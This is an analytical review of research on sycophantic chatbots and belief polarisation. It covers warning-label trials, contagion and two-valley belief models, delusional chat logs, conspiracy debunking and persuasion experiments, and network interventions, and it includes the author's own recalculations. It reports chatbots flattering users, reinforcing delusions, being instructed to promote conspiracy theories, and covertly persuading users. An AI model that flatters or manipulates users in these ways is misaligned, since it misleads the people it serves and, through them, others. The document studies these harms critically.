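In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on a sycophantic chatbot. They recruited people online who had had a dispute with someone, for example over excluding a person or interfering in someone else's business. Each of the 2,610 participants in the final sample discussed their dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

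The conversations differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect. A third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth read the same text plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between each of the last two groups and the group that saw no banner.

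| Measure | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

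Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence, and may give a false sense of protection. Their data support a weaker claim. Participants' belief that they were in the right fell by almost as much as their rating of the chatbot's objectivity, and only one of these changes was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers also decided to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For the plain flattery warning, the data are compatible with improvements of up to 0.19 in people's belief that they were right and 0.17 in their intention to repair the relationship, so by the researchers' standard its effect on both outcomes is undecided.

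The experiment also had no group with an impartial chatbot, so it cannot show what share of the flattery's influence a warning removed. Still, any benefit was small. The data rule out an effect as large as the 0.25 standard deviations that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found when they revealed a persuasive chatbot's instructions.

One possible reason is that neither warning made participants feel less understood, validated or cared for. If flattery works through those feelings, telling people a fact about the chatbot may not weaken its effect. People may also accept that flattery sways others while doubting that it sways them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju of political conversations, which are more relevant to polarisation than personal disputes. In that study, warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused.

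What people say about a chatbot is a poor guide to whether a warning has protected them. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), warnings shown during a manipulative conversation made people less likely to comply with the chatbot but did not increase their reported awareness of manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), disclosing the chatbot's manipulative tactics reduced the shift in people's beliefs and led them to rate the chatbot as much less ethical and reliable. Both warnings concerned what the chatbot was doing in the current conversation, whereas the banners about flattery described a general tendency.

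### From the user to a listener

Konigsberg argues that sycophancy has what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on people who took no part in producing it. Konigsberg's model runs a conversation between the user and chatbot of Chandra and colleagues for 50 rounds, and then has the user talk to a listener for 10 rounds.

In each round, the user reports an observation of the kind they would expect to see, given what they now believe, without flattering the listener or trying to persuade them. A user certain of the truth reports something that supports it 60% of the time, a user at even odds 50%, and a user certain of the falsehood 40%. The listener takes each report for genuine evidence and multiplies or divides their odds by 1.5. Konigsberg defines contagion as how much lower the listener's average belief in the truth ends up than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot.

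Konigsberg argues for three propositions. The first is that any sycophancy produces some contagion, and that more sycophancy or a longer chat never produces less. The second is that informed users pass on less than naive users but still pass on some, and that the amount rises in proportion to how often they are deluded themselves. The third is that restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces contagion without ending it.

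In the simulation's 120,465 trials, contagion for naive users is close to zero at sycophancy rates of 0.1 and 0.2, clearly detectable at 0.3, and 11.4 percentage points at a rate of 1. For informed users it still reaches 9.8 points, although fewer than 0.2% of them become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with about half of naive users. When the chatbot may say only true things, contagion is 1.6 points for naive users and indistinguishable from zero for informed users.

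Konigsberg's main conclusion concerns informed users, who seem to protect themselves almost completely but barely protect their listeners. The paper compares these users to people who carry an infection without symptoms. Friends discount what a deluded user says because it sounds wrong, but an informed user sounds moderate and thoughtful, so friends absorb the remaining bias without noticing.

### Two measures that cannot be compared

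The contrast depends heavily on how Konigsberg measures the two harms. Konigsberg counts a user as harmed only if they become more than 99% certain of the falsehood, but measures contagion as a shift in an average over all listeners. So if an informed user learns nothing and ends at 50%, a listener who then learns nothing from that user counts as harmed, even though the user does not.

Most of the contrast disappears when users and listeners are both measured by the fall in their average belief in the truth. On this measure, awareness protects users about as little as it protects listeners. Konigsberg's proofs show that contagion is proportional to the user's fall. A calculation made for this text, using the simulation's settings and a listener who starts at even odds, puts contagion at about 30% of that fall. Contagion of 11.4 points among naive users therefore implies that their belief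 in the truth ended 38 points lower on average than it would have with an impartial chatbot. For informed users, contagion of 9.8 points implies a fall of 32 points.

The case π = 1 can be worked out without simulation. The chatbot's replies then contain no information about the world, so nothing in the model favours the true claim over the false one. Users who start at even odds must therefore average 50% afterwards, whether or not they know about the flattery, and so must their listeners. The difference between 11.4 and 9.8 can only come from chance, or from informed users learning less than naive ones from the impartial chatbot used as the comparison. If the comparison is the same for both kinds of user, as Konigsberg's proof assumes, the claim that informed users always pass on less is false at π = 1.

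The modelled listener never discounts what the user says, however odd it sounds, so in the model a user's confident errors mislead listeners more than mild ones do. A user who is certain of the falsehood leaves the average listener at about 35% belief in the truth, while a user who leans only mildly towards it, at 40% belief in the truth, leaves the listener at 47%. Real listeners may well discount wild claims, but testing this would require a modelled listener who judges how reliable the speaker is, which Konigsberg lists as future work.

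Konigsberg's result that informed users are almost completely protected also calls for caution, because moderate sycophancy still made them spiral more often in the original simulations. Konigsberg ran half as many rounds, and only 800 to 1,500 trials per setting for informed users, compared with 10,000 in the original. A rate of 0.2% in 1,000 trials is two users, too few to detect a small increase.

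### What the average hides

Contagion measures a loss of accuracy but does not measure how far apart people are, which is the larger problem for polarisation. The table shows the results of the same calculation for listeners who start at even odds, when the chatbot is either impartial or fully sycophantic and free to fabricate.

| The user | User's belief in the truth after the chat | Listener's average belief in the truth |
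|---|---|---|
| Naive, impartial chatbot | 89% on average | 62% |
| Naive, sycophantic chatbot | Near 100% for half, near 0% for half | 50% overall: 65% for half, 35% for half |
| Informed, sycophantic chatbot | Mostly near 50% | About 50% for most |

The second and third rows have the same overall average, so they count as equally contagious, but naive users pull their listeners about 30 points apart, while informed users hardly separate theirs. If warnings worked on people as they do in the model, they would do a lot to stop polarisation from spreading. Konigsberg draws nearly the opposite lesson. The listeners would still not learn the truth from these users, as they could have from a well-informed friend.

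At π = 1, the average loss consists entirely of that missing truth. The average listener starts and ends at 50%, so the 11.4 points are progress they didn't make. At π = 0.8, contagion from naive users is 9.8 points, but the average listener still ends at about 52%, slightly better informed than before the conversation.

The low figure for truth-only replies also averages over users who reach opposite beliefs. In the calculation from the previous section, about 15% of naive users with a fully sycophantic truth-only chatbot eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood. Contagion is still only 1.6 points, because the chatbot also encourages users who are right. Those users hear a supporting fact in 84% of rounds, compared with 60% from an impartial chatbot, and their extra certainty nearly offsets the others' mistakes in the average. The 1.6-point figure also depends on the chatbot having only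 two facts to choose from.

Combining the two remedies looks best for listeners. Konigsberg's estimates for that case are slightly below zero at several sycophancy rates, meaning that listeners ended a little closer to the truth than with an impartial chatbot. Konigsberg treats this as noise, which it may be, but the effect could also be real. If a user knows that the chatbot always picks the more agreeable of two true facts, a contradicting reply tells the user that both facts pointed the other way, and the user's odds should move by a factor of 2.25 instead of 1.5. An agreeing reply should move them by a factor of only 1.31. Together, such replies would move the user's log-odds towards the truth between 22% and 45% faster per round than an impartial chatbot's replies.

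In the simulation, users have to learn how sycophantic the chatbot is, so any advantage would be smaller. The average also doesn't show the extra spirals that this combination still allowed in the original model, because the typical user can learn as well as before while a few end up badly misled.

### What a model with users on both sides would need

In Konigsberg's chain of two conversations, the listener cannot talk the user out of a belief. Konigsberg notes that the chain also leaves out cases where two people hear the same biased claim from one friend and then confirm it to each other.

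A model of polarisation would start with people on opposite sides of a question, each with a sycophantic chatbot. Chats with the chatbots would alternate with conversations between people, because a friend's objection in the first week can change what a user asks the chatbot in the second. Both sides would revise their beliefs each time. One would need to measure the gap between the groups as well as each group's distance from the truth, and to run the model once without chatbots and once without conversations between people to separate their effects.

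Such a model could show what happens if only one side heeds a warning. In the two-person example from the first section, suppose the two start at log-odds of +1 and −1, each chatbot's reinforcement is 0.10 and contact is 0.03. If a warning halves the reinforcement for the first person only, the gap still grows, but by about 1.5% a round instead of 4%. The average belief, which would otherwise have stayed at zero, drifts towards the person who ignored the warning, whether or not that person is right. Konigsberg's model could not show this, because it has only one chatbot user, who starts with no opinion.

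### Provenance labels and friction on resharing

Since warnings act only on the user, Konigsberg recommends measures that act on content as it spreads. Provenance labels would show where content came from, so that people who receive it later could take its origin into account. Friction, such as a delay or an extra step before forwarding a post, would slow the spread of distorted claims. The simulation models neither measure, so it provides no evidence about how well they work.

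The model can still be extended to cover simple versions of them. Suppose that a label leads listeners to give each report half its usual weight on the log-odds scale, or that friction halves the number of reports from ten to five. By the same calculation as before, the two changes reduce polarisation by almost the same amount. When naive users have talked to a fully sycophantic chatbot, the gap between the listeners of correct and mistaken users shrinks from 30 points to 17 or 18.

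Friction also reduces contagion in this calculation, from about 12 points to about 7, but it does not help either group of listeners. The average listener of a user with a sycophantic chatbot stays at 50%. The difference shrinks only because listeners of users with an impartial chatbot now reach 57% instead of 62%. Silencing everyone would reduce contagion to zero in the same way. Friction would do better if it slowed false claims more than true ones, but this calculation does not include that possibility.

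Labels may also fail in practice. The user in Konigsberg's model tells a friend what they believe, perhaps weeks after the chat, so there is no post or image to which a label could stay attached. And people may ignore the labels they do see. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier study in which labelling written persuasive messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They add that their own experiment cannot show whether labels help in social media feeds, where readers may not otherwise know who or what wrote a post.

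Konigsberg also considers a wider form of the problem, in which sycophantic text spreads into search results and other people's writing until nobody can trace it to a particular conversation. Labels and sceptical listeners would then be of little use, and Konigsberg concludes that companies must address the problem earlier by changing how they train their models. Even when the origin is still known, an "AI-generated" label applies to both flattering and impartial replies, so a listener who discounts everything with that label will also discount correct replies.

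## Giving users evidence against what they believe

Warnings and labels tell people about the chatbot, but an intervention can also show users facts that count against their beliefs. In the two-person example from the first section, only evidence moved the average belief towards the truth, so this remedy could make beliefs more accurate on average, which more contact between people cannot do. Whether it works depends on how much evidence it takes to shift an established belief and whether people accept evidence they did not want.

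### A belief with two resting places

Ghosh and colleagues picture one user's belief as a ball rolling over a landscape and settling in a valley. The ball's position, *H*, is the log-odds the user gives to a false view, so a positive *H* means that they lean towards it. The ball moves as follows, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718:

rate of change of *H* = *r*₁(1 + e⁻ᴴ) − *r*₂(1 + eᴴ) + *aH* − *kμ* − *kε*

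- *r*₁(1 + e⁻ᴴ) is the user's own pull towards the false view, which is strongest when they firmly reject it.
- *r*₂(1 + eᴴ) is their own pull towards the accurate view, which is strongest when they are sure of the false one.
- *aH* is the sycophantic chatbot's reinforcement, which grows with the strength of the belief in either direction.
- *kμ* is the steady push of outside evidence towards the accurate view. The quality of the evidence is *μ*, and *k* is the weight the user gives it.
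- *kε* is random variation in the evidence from moment to moment.

Without a chatbot or any evidence, the first two terms balance when the user's odds are *r*₁ to *r*₂. For a user with no lean, both rates equal *r*, and the threshold from the first section, where one resting point becomes two, is *a* = 2*r*. Above that threshold, a ridge separates the two valleys, and more sycophancy deepens them. If the user leans one way, the valley on that side is deeper. A second valley can then exist only if *a*² is greater than 4*r*₁*r*₂, and that may not be enough.

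One of the paper's simulations sets *r*₁ to 0.6, *r*₂ to 0.4, *a* to 2.5 and *k* to 0.3. Without the chatbot, this user would settle at 60% belief in the false view. Ghosh and colleagues start 50 runs very close to even odds, and random variation helps determine which valley each run ends in. Solving the equation without evidence puts the valleys at 95% and 10% belief in the false view, with the ridge between them at 43%. The chatbot can therefore turn a mild lean into near-certainty, and can also leave two people with the same lean on opposite sides.

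### Why late evidence has to be stronger

Evidence pushes the user's belief towards the accurate view, but the user can stay on the inaccurate side if the evidence is too weak. The table shows how strong steady evidence must be to bring the user to the accurate side. It was calculated for this report from the same equation and settings, and ignores random variation.

| User's belief in the false view when the evidence starts | Strength of evidence (*μ*) needed |
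|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 3.4 |
| 70% | 5.5 |
| 80% | 7.4 |
| 86% or more | 7.9 |

Evidence of strength 5 would bring back a user who is 60% confident in the belief. A user who is already 80% confident would grow more confident despite the same evidence, settling at about 93%.

The evidence also has to last until the user is over the ridge. If it stops sooner, the user slides back to 95%. From the bottom of the valley, the crossing takes about 2.8 units of the model's time at a strength of 10 and about 0.7 at a strength of 20, so doubling the strength cuts the time by about three-quarters. These units do not correspond to hours or days.

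Evidence is much more effective when sycophancy is weaker. Halving *a* lowers the strength needed to free an entrenched user from 7.9 to about 2. However, this user leans towards the false view, and with weaker sycophancy the only valley left is on that side, at about 87%, so the evidence would have to continue to stop the user from returning there.

Two kinds of evidence fail in any quantity. Perfectly balanced evidence has a *μ* of zero, so it does not move the entrenched user, however much weight they give it. Evidence that the chatbot picks to suit the user adds to *a*, as the first section noted. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend checking where the chatbot's sources come from.

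They did not fit the model to data, and nobody has shown that real beliefs sit in valleys like these. But experiments could test the model's prediction that, while the flattery continues, the effect of evidence that moves someone only part of the way will wear off.

### A chatbot that agrees with itself

*The Dynamics of Delusion* fits a model to real conversations, though it tracks messages rather than beliefs. Its chat logs, from 19 people, contain 390,447 messages. Many of these people joined through a support group. An earlier analysis of the same logs, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages.

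A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. In the statistical model, each endorsement makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades as the conversation goes on. The table gives the strength, in log-odds, of each of the four routes this influence can take.

| Influence | Strength of one message | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
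| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users trigger sharp but brief jumps in delusion. The delusion persists mostly because the chatbot stays consistent with what it has already written. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its own earlier endorsements of the delusion multiplied the odds of another by more than seven. Users' own earlier endorsements had an effect that large in under 3% of their messages.

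A fact that a user brings into a long conversation competes with everything the chatbot has already endorsed there, and even a chatbot that stopped flattering the latest message could repeat its old mistakes. *The Dynamics of Delusion* therefore recommends testing both whether chatbots avoid bad replies and whether they can recover after giving one. According to the fitted figures, ten replies in a row without an endorsement would reduce the influence of earlier replies to about 6% of its original strength. Starting a new conversation might have the same effect immediately if the chatbot kept no memory of the old one.

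Ghosh and colleagues suggest that users can also test a chatbot by starting several separate conversations while undecided and hinting at a slightly different view in each. If the chatbot gives conflicting evidence across them, it is probably following the hints.

The statistical model has no term for refusals or corrections, so it cannot estimate the effect of counter-evidence. It also shows only that chatbots' endorsements help predict users' later endorsements, and an unmeasured factor could explain that link.

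### The fear that corrections backfire

Everything so far assumes that evidence moves people towards the view it supports. The main objection is that people with a stake in a belief will dismiss evidence against it, or even hold the belief more strongly. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises the debate. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported that corrections in news articles sometimes strengthened misperceptions among readers already inclined to hold them, which became known as the backfire effect. In 2019, Wood and Porter tested for this effect among thousands of people and across dozens of polarised issues, and found that it was rare and that corrections generally moved people towards the facts.

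*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories, which should be hard to correct because a believer can treat any correction as part of the plot. Its two experiments covered 2,193 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. A chatbot then argued against it with evidence chosen to answer their reasons. On a 100-point scale, average belief fell by 10.9 points in the first experiment and by 14.6 in the second, where it fell by only 1.4 among people who chatted about something else. The difference between those two groups was 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect.

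The researchers also removed possible causes one at a time. Belief still fell by 9.1 points when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 points when the conversation was presented as a debate. A single tailored message without a conversation reduced belief by 11.8 points. The effect weakened sharply only when the chatbot had to persuade without facts or arguments. It used stories and appeals to feeling instead, and belief fell by 3.8 points.

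Even among participants whose friends and family most widely shared the theory, the chatbot lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. This is encouraging for a divided population, although each person took part alone, with no friends present to dispute the chatbot's arguments.

These averages include people who resisted the evidence. Of the 1,058 people who received evidence in the first experiment and explained their reaction afterwards, 474 had kept or raised their rating. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards their theory ended up leaning against it, so most still believed it, though less firmly.

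### Testing the effect of timing

The two-valley model implies that the most convinced people should be the hardest to move. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell at every starting level, including among the most convinced fifth, and the second experiment found no sign that initial belief altered the effect. In an earlier experiment by the same team, the reduction was almost unchanged after two months. If most people move only part of the way and stay there, either their beliefs do not sit in steep valleys or nothing was pushing them back. The second explanation is quite possible, since the design included no flattering chatbot.

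Evidence from the first days of a rumour is similar but less clear. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with people who believed conspiracy theories about a recent event. The first had 472 participants and ran 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second had 1,042 and ran about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In each, the chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points (0.37 to 0.38 standard deviations) compared with an irrelevant chat. A list of 15 checked facts lowered it much less.

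The researchers suggest that people did not yet hold these beliefs firmly. Even so, the effect was only about half as large as for the older theories in *Just the Facts*. Little was known so soon after the events, and after the Trump shooting the chatbot relied more on urging caution and careful sourcing. Beliefs may be easiest to change when there is the least evidence to offer, which would make the advice to correct them early harder to follow than the model implies.

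The benefit carried over unevenly to later events. Two months after the first Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, assignment to the chatbot had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a correction after flattery. The researchers had a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, then told participants that the chatbot had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points and then fell by 19.2, ending lower than it began. But the correction came within minutes, along with an admission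 of deceit that people in a real spiral can't count on getting.

### Where people do harden

Corrections do sometimes backfire. In the *Crowdsourced Study*, a chatbot used only factual information but framed it in terms of particular values. When those values clashed with participants' positions, some participants reported becoming more committed to their positions. The researchers attribute this to a threat to people's values rather than to the facts. This suggests that the same evidence could reduce or increase disagreement, depending on whose values the chatbot appeals to.

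*When Truth Misleads* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Belief moved away from the truth in 39% of observations after standard fact-checks, compared with 14% after fact-checks framed to suit the audience. The rate was highest among moderate sceptics, at 50%. However, this measure counts even slight movements away from the truth, so ordinary wavering between two ratings inflates it. Some groups were also too small to support firm conclusions.

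Psychiatrists define a clinical delusion partly by its resistance to conflicting evidence, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* cites clinical work in which contradicting a delusion often fails. The conspiracy trials recruited members of the public for short online surveys, so their results apply more to ordinary political division than to the people in the chat logs.

People are also harder to persuade when they distrust the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT defend economists' consensus view against people's misconceptions. It persuaded people less when they had reason to think it was politically biased. In the two-valley equation, distrust corresponds to a smaller *k*, and halving *k* doubles the quality of evidence required. If one political camp comes to distrust a chatbot, the chatbot's corrections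 will mostly reach the other camp.

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

Voters have shifted too, though by less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. PsyPost's article *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that they recruited thousands of voters, and that a chat of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters*. The effect on belief in conspiracy theories lasted much better.

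In these trials, participants agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that slips its arguments into everyday use. They gave 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. That group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, a single open conversation moved the views of people whose assistant had been neutral by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical ballot, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

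The assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in that group never saw it do so. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more arguments but did not change their views any more than other users did, so rarity alone does not explain the result. A passing remark of about 50 words seems too weak. Someone in a delusional spiral raises the subject constantly, so a chatbot would have far more chances to respond, but it would probably need to argue the point openly and at length.

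A company could lose users if its assistant argues openly. People found even the discreet assistant slightly more biased and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it, although their actual use did not measurably fall while they were being paid. When Velez and colleagues scored replies with a model that predicts what users like, openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower than discreet ones, so training on user approval would tend to remove the replies that change minds.

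Some people leave during the argument. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with 3 in a group half the size that discussed cats and dogs. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, under 1% of participants dropped out when given a single message and 5% when given the full conversation, but the message had about four-fifths of the conversation's effect. A company worried about losing users may therefore do better with one well-chosen reply.

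### Errors, false balance and the choice of evidence

The evidence a chatbot gives is sometimes wrong. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the chatbot told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before the murder. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. It found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

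On a settled question, a safeguard that shows every user the case against their view has the same drawback as a chatbot that contradicts everyone, because it can mislead users whose view is accurate. In the numerical case above, moving a user out of the false view takes evidence of strength 7.9, but moving a user out of the accurate view takes a misleading push of only 3.2, since this user leans towards the false view to begin with. A chatbot that opposed everyone with a strength of 8 would correct the user who holds the false view and mislead the user who holds the accurate one. Velez and colleagues' open conversations shifted views in both directions, moving supporters of a basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. That may be a fair way to narrow a divide over a policy on which reasonable people differ, but it would not be for vaccine safety.

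Someone has to decide which way the evidence points, and the method works whichever way they choose. Across four experiments with 3,996 people, Costello and colleagues instructed chatbots to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. In the first, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, though the debunking chatbot got better ratings when the researchers pooled all four experiments.

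Telling the model to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. The instruction left the fall in belief at 11.0 points. The remaining rise came largely from true statements arranged to mislead, which is also how truth-only sycophancy works. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election trials, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

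In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat. After debunking, the share willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22. Chatbots that promoted the theory changed these intentions much less, even when they had changed beliefs just as much. People may be more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe. If so, a correction would reach a user's friends more readily than a delusion would.

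## Placing well-informed people at the hubs of a network

Correcting people one at a time is slow, and those who most need correcting may not agree to the conversation. An alternative is to inform a few people whom many others listen to. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh and colleagues test this in a model of a population where people influence one another and each has a sycophantic chatbot. They place informed people, called teachers, at the hubs and conclude that a few fast-learning teachers work better than many slow ones. Whether their equations support this conclusion depends on what the teachers believe at the start and how one counts the cost.

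### Ordinary people and teachers

Each ordinary person *i* gives a false claim the log-odds *Hᵢ*, which are positive when they lean towards it. Their belief changes as follows:

rate of change of *Hᵢ* = *h*(*Hᵢ*) + *J* × (sum of *Hₗ* − *Hᵢ* over ordinary neighbours) + *J* × (sum of *H_A* − *Hᵢ* over teachers they know) − noise

- *h*(*Hᵢ*) is the two-valley equation for a single user from the previous section. It contains the person's own leanings (*r*₁ and *r*₂), the chatbot's reinforcement (*a*) and steady outside evidence.
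- *J* is the strength of conformity. Every tie adds its own pull, so someone with twenty ties feels more social pressure than someone with three.
- *H_A* is the teachers' belief, which is the same for all of them.

Teachers may start out as mistaken as everyone else, but they learn the truth at a constant speed *v*:

*H_A*(*t*) = *H_A*(0) − *vt*

Nothing else affects them. They ignore their neighbours, and no chatbot flatters them.

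How much the teachers matter depends on *ω*, the share of all ties that lead to a teacher. In a network with random ties, Ghosh and colleagues set *ω* equal to the teachers' share of the population, *ρ*. In a scale-free network, where a few people have an enormous number of ties, hubs give the teachers a much larger *ω*:

*ω* = *f*^(1/(*γ*−1)) × *ρ*^((*γ*−2)/(*γ*−1))

Here *γ* describes how quickly large hubs become rare, and *f* is the share of targeted hubs who become teachers. When *γ* is 3, a standard value for such networks, the formula reduces to √(*fρ*). If every targeted hub agrees, teachers who make up 1% of the population hold 10% of the ties. If only half agree, recruiting ten teachers from 1,000 people requires approaching the twenty largest hubs, and the ten who accept hold about 7% of the ties.

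### When the mistaken state disappears

To find out when the population escapes its mistake, Ghosh and colleagues follow the average belief of ordinary people, *m*. They assume that conformity keeps everyone close to this average, so the pulls between ordinary neighbours cancel out:

rate of change of *m* = *h*(*m*) + *J*⟨*k*⟩*ω*(*H_A* − *m*)

⟨*k*⟩ is the average number of ties per person. Suppose that *a* is 2, *r*₁ is 0.8 and *r*₂ is 0.4, and that the evidence has a strength *μ* of 0.5 and a weight *kₛ* of 1. Without teachers, the average can settle at either 93% or 24% belief in the false claim, with a tipping point at 39%. As the teachers move towards the truth, the higher resting point falls and the tipping point rises. They meet at a belief *m** and disappear, so the average can no longer settle on the false side.

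The meeting point depends on what Ghosh and colleagues call the resilience constant, *C*:

*C* = (*a* − *J*⟨*k*⟩*ω*) / (2√(*r*₁*r*₂))

*m** = arccosh(*C*) − ½ ln(*r*₂/*r*₁)

The function arccosh is real only when *C* is at least 1. Below that, the chatbot's reinforcement is too weak to create a separate mistaken state that would need tipping.

At the tipping time, *t_c*, the teachers' pull exactly balances *h*(*m**), the force that would otherwise push the average back up. Putting the teachers' path into that balance gives a shorter version of the published formula:

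*t_c* = [*H_A*(0) − *m** + *h*(*m**)/(*J*⟨*k*⟩*ω*)] / *v*

For example, let *J*⟨*k*⟩ be 0.6, *ω* be 0.1 and *v* be 0.2, and let the teachers start at 0.5, or 62% belief in the false claim. Then *C* is 1.71 and *m** is 1.48, or 81% belief. The force *h*(*m**) is 1.285, and dividing it by 0.06 gives 21.4, so the teachers have to reach a point 21.4 below *m**, at about −19.9. That is 20.4 from where they started, so at a speed of 0.2 they take 102 units of the model's time to get there. The average belief lags slightly and passes even odds at about 113 units.

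Making the chatbot less agreeable, by lowering *a* from 2 to 1.5, cuts the teachers' tipping time from 102 to 48. But the accurate resting point then exists only while the teachers are active. If they stopped, the population would drift back to 88% belief in the false claim. With *a* at 2, they could stop once average belief had fallen below the ridge at 39%, and it would settle at 24%.

### What the simulations found

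The main simulations use 1,000 people in a Barabási–Albert network, a scale-free network in which newcomers connect mostly to people who already have many ties. People start very close to even odds. Ghosh and colleagues ran 50 such networks with the targeting parameter *f* at 0.05, which they describe as a small targeted fraction of hubs, although their derivation defines *f* as the success rate among those targeted. The average belief stayed on the false side without teachers, but eventually left it when teachers were added.

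Simulated tipping times came closer to the formula's predictions as Barabási–Albert networks grew, and matched them well in networks with random ties and in networks where everyone has the same number of ties. They no longer matched when conformity was very weak, because people then no longer stay close to the average.

The formula also failed in Watts–Strogatz networks, in which most people are tied to their near neighbours and a few ties lead further away. A person's friends tend to be friends with each other in such a network, so a group can differ from the rest of the population for a long time. This is a serious exception, since real social networks are clustered too.

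The printed default settings set *a* to 1 and keep *r*₁ and *r*₂ at 0.8 and 0.4, which makes *C* about 0.88 at most, too low for the tipping formula. They also fail the two-valley condition that Ghosh and colleagues derived for a single user, since *a*² is 1, which is less than 4*r*₁*r*₂ at 1.28. With these defaults, the equation has only one resting point, at 77% belief in the false claim. A population without teachers stays there. Teachers move it gradually, without a tipping point, and it would return to 77% if they stopped. The simulations that show teachers rescuing the population at these settings are therefore not examples of the escape that the formula describes.

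### A few fast teachers or many slow ones

Ghosh and colleagues then ask how to spend a limited budget, *B*, which they define as *ω* times *v*. Doubling the teachers' share of ties therefore means halving their speed. Replacing *v* with *B*/*ω* in the tipping time gives

*t_c* = [*ω*(*H_A*(0) − *m**) + *h*(*m**)/(*J*⟨*k*⟩)] / *B*

A change in *ω* also moves *m** slightly, but the effects of that movement on the two terms cancel, because the slope of *h* at *m** is exactly *J*⟨*k*⟩*ω*. What remains is a simple rule:

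change in *t_c* per unit of *ω* = (*H_A*(0) − *m**) / *B*

Teachers who start out more mistaken than *m** at first hold the population deep in error, so a larger *ω* delays the rescue. A few fast teachers are best in this case, because small numbers limit their early influence and they get through that stage quickly. Teachers who start out less mistaken than *m** pull the population in a useful direction from the start, so a larger *ω* speeds up the rescue, and many slow teachers are best.

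In the worked case, the rule gives (0.5 − 1.48)/0.02, or −49, so raising *ω* by 0.1 should shorten the time by about 4.9 units. The full formula gives a drop of 4.8, from 102.2 to 97.4. The table repeats the comparison for teachers with other starting beliefs.

| Teachers' starting belief in the false claim | Tipping time with *ω* = 0.1, *v* = 0.2 | Tipping time with *ω* = 0.2, *v* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
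| 93%, like everyone else | 112 | 118 |
| 62% | 102 | 97 |
| 5% | 85 | 63 |

Ghosh and colleagues state in their introduction that a few fast teachers are better than spreading the effort if the teachers begin with a wrong belief like other people's. But being wrong is not enough, since the teachers in the middle row lean towards the false claim and spreading the effort still works better. The advantage of spreading is largest in the bottom row, where the teachers are closest to what most people would mean by well-informed.

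The budget simulations all start the teachers above *m**, so they could only favour concentration. The paper's conclusion recommends concentration without stating this condition, and describes the recommendation as independent of the network's density and the strength of conformity. The rule for the slope looks the same in every network, but *m** depends on both density and conformity.

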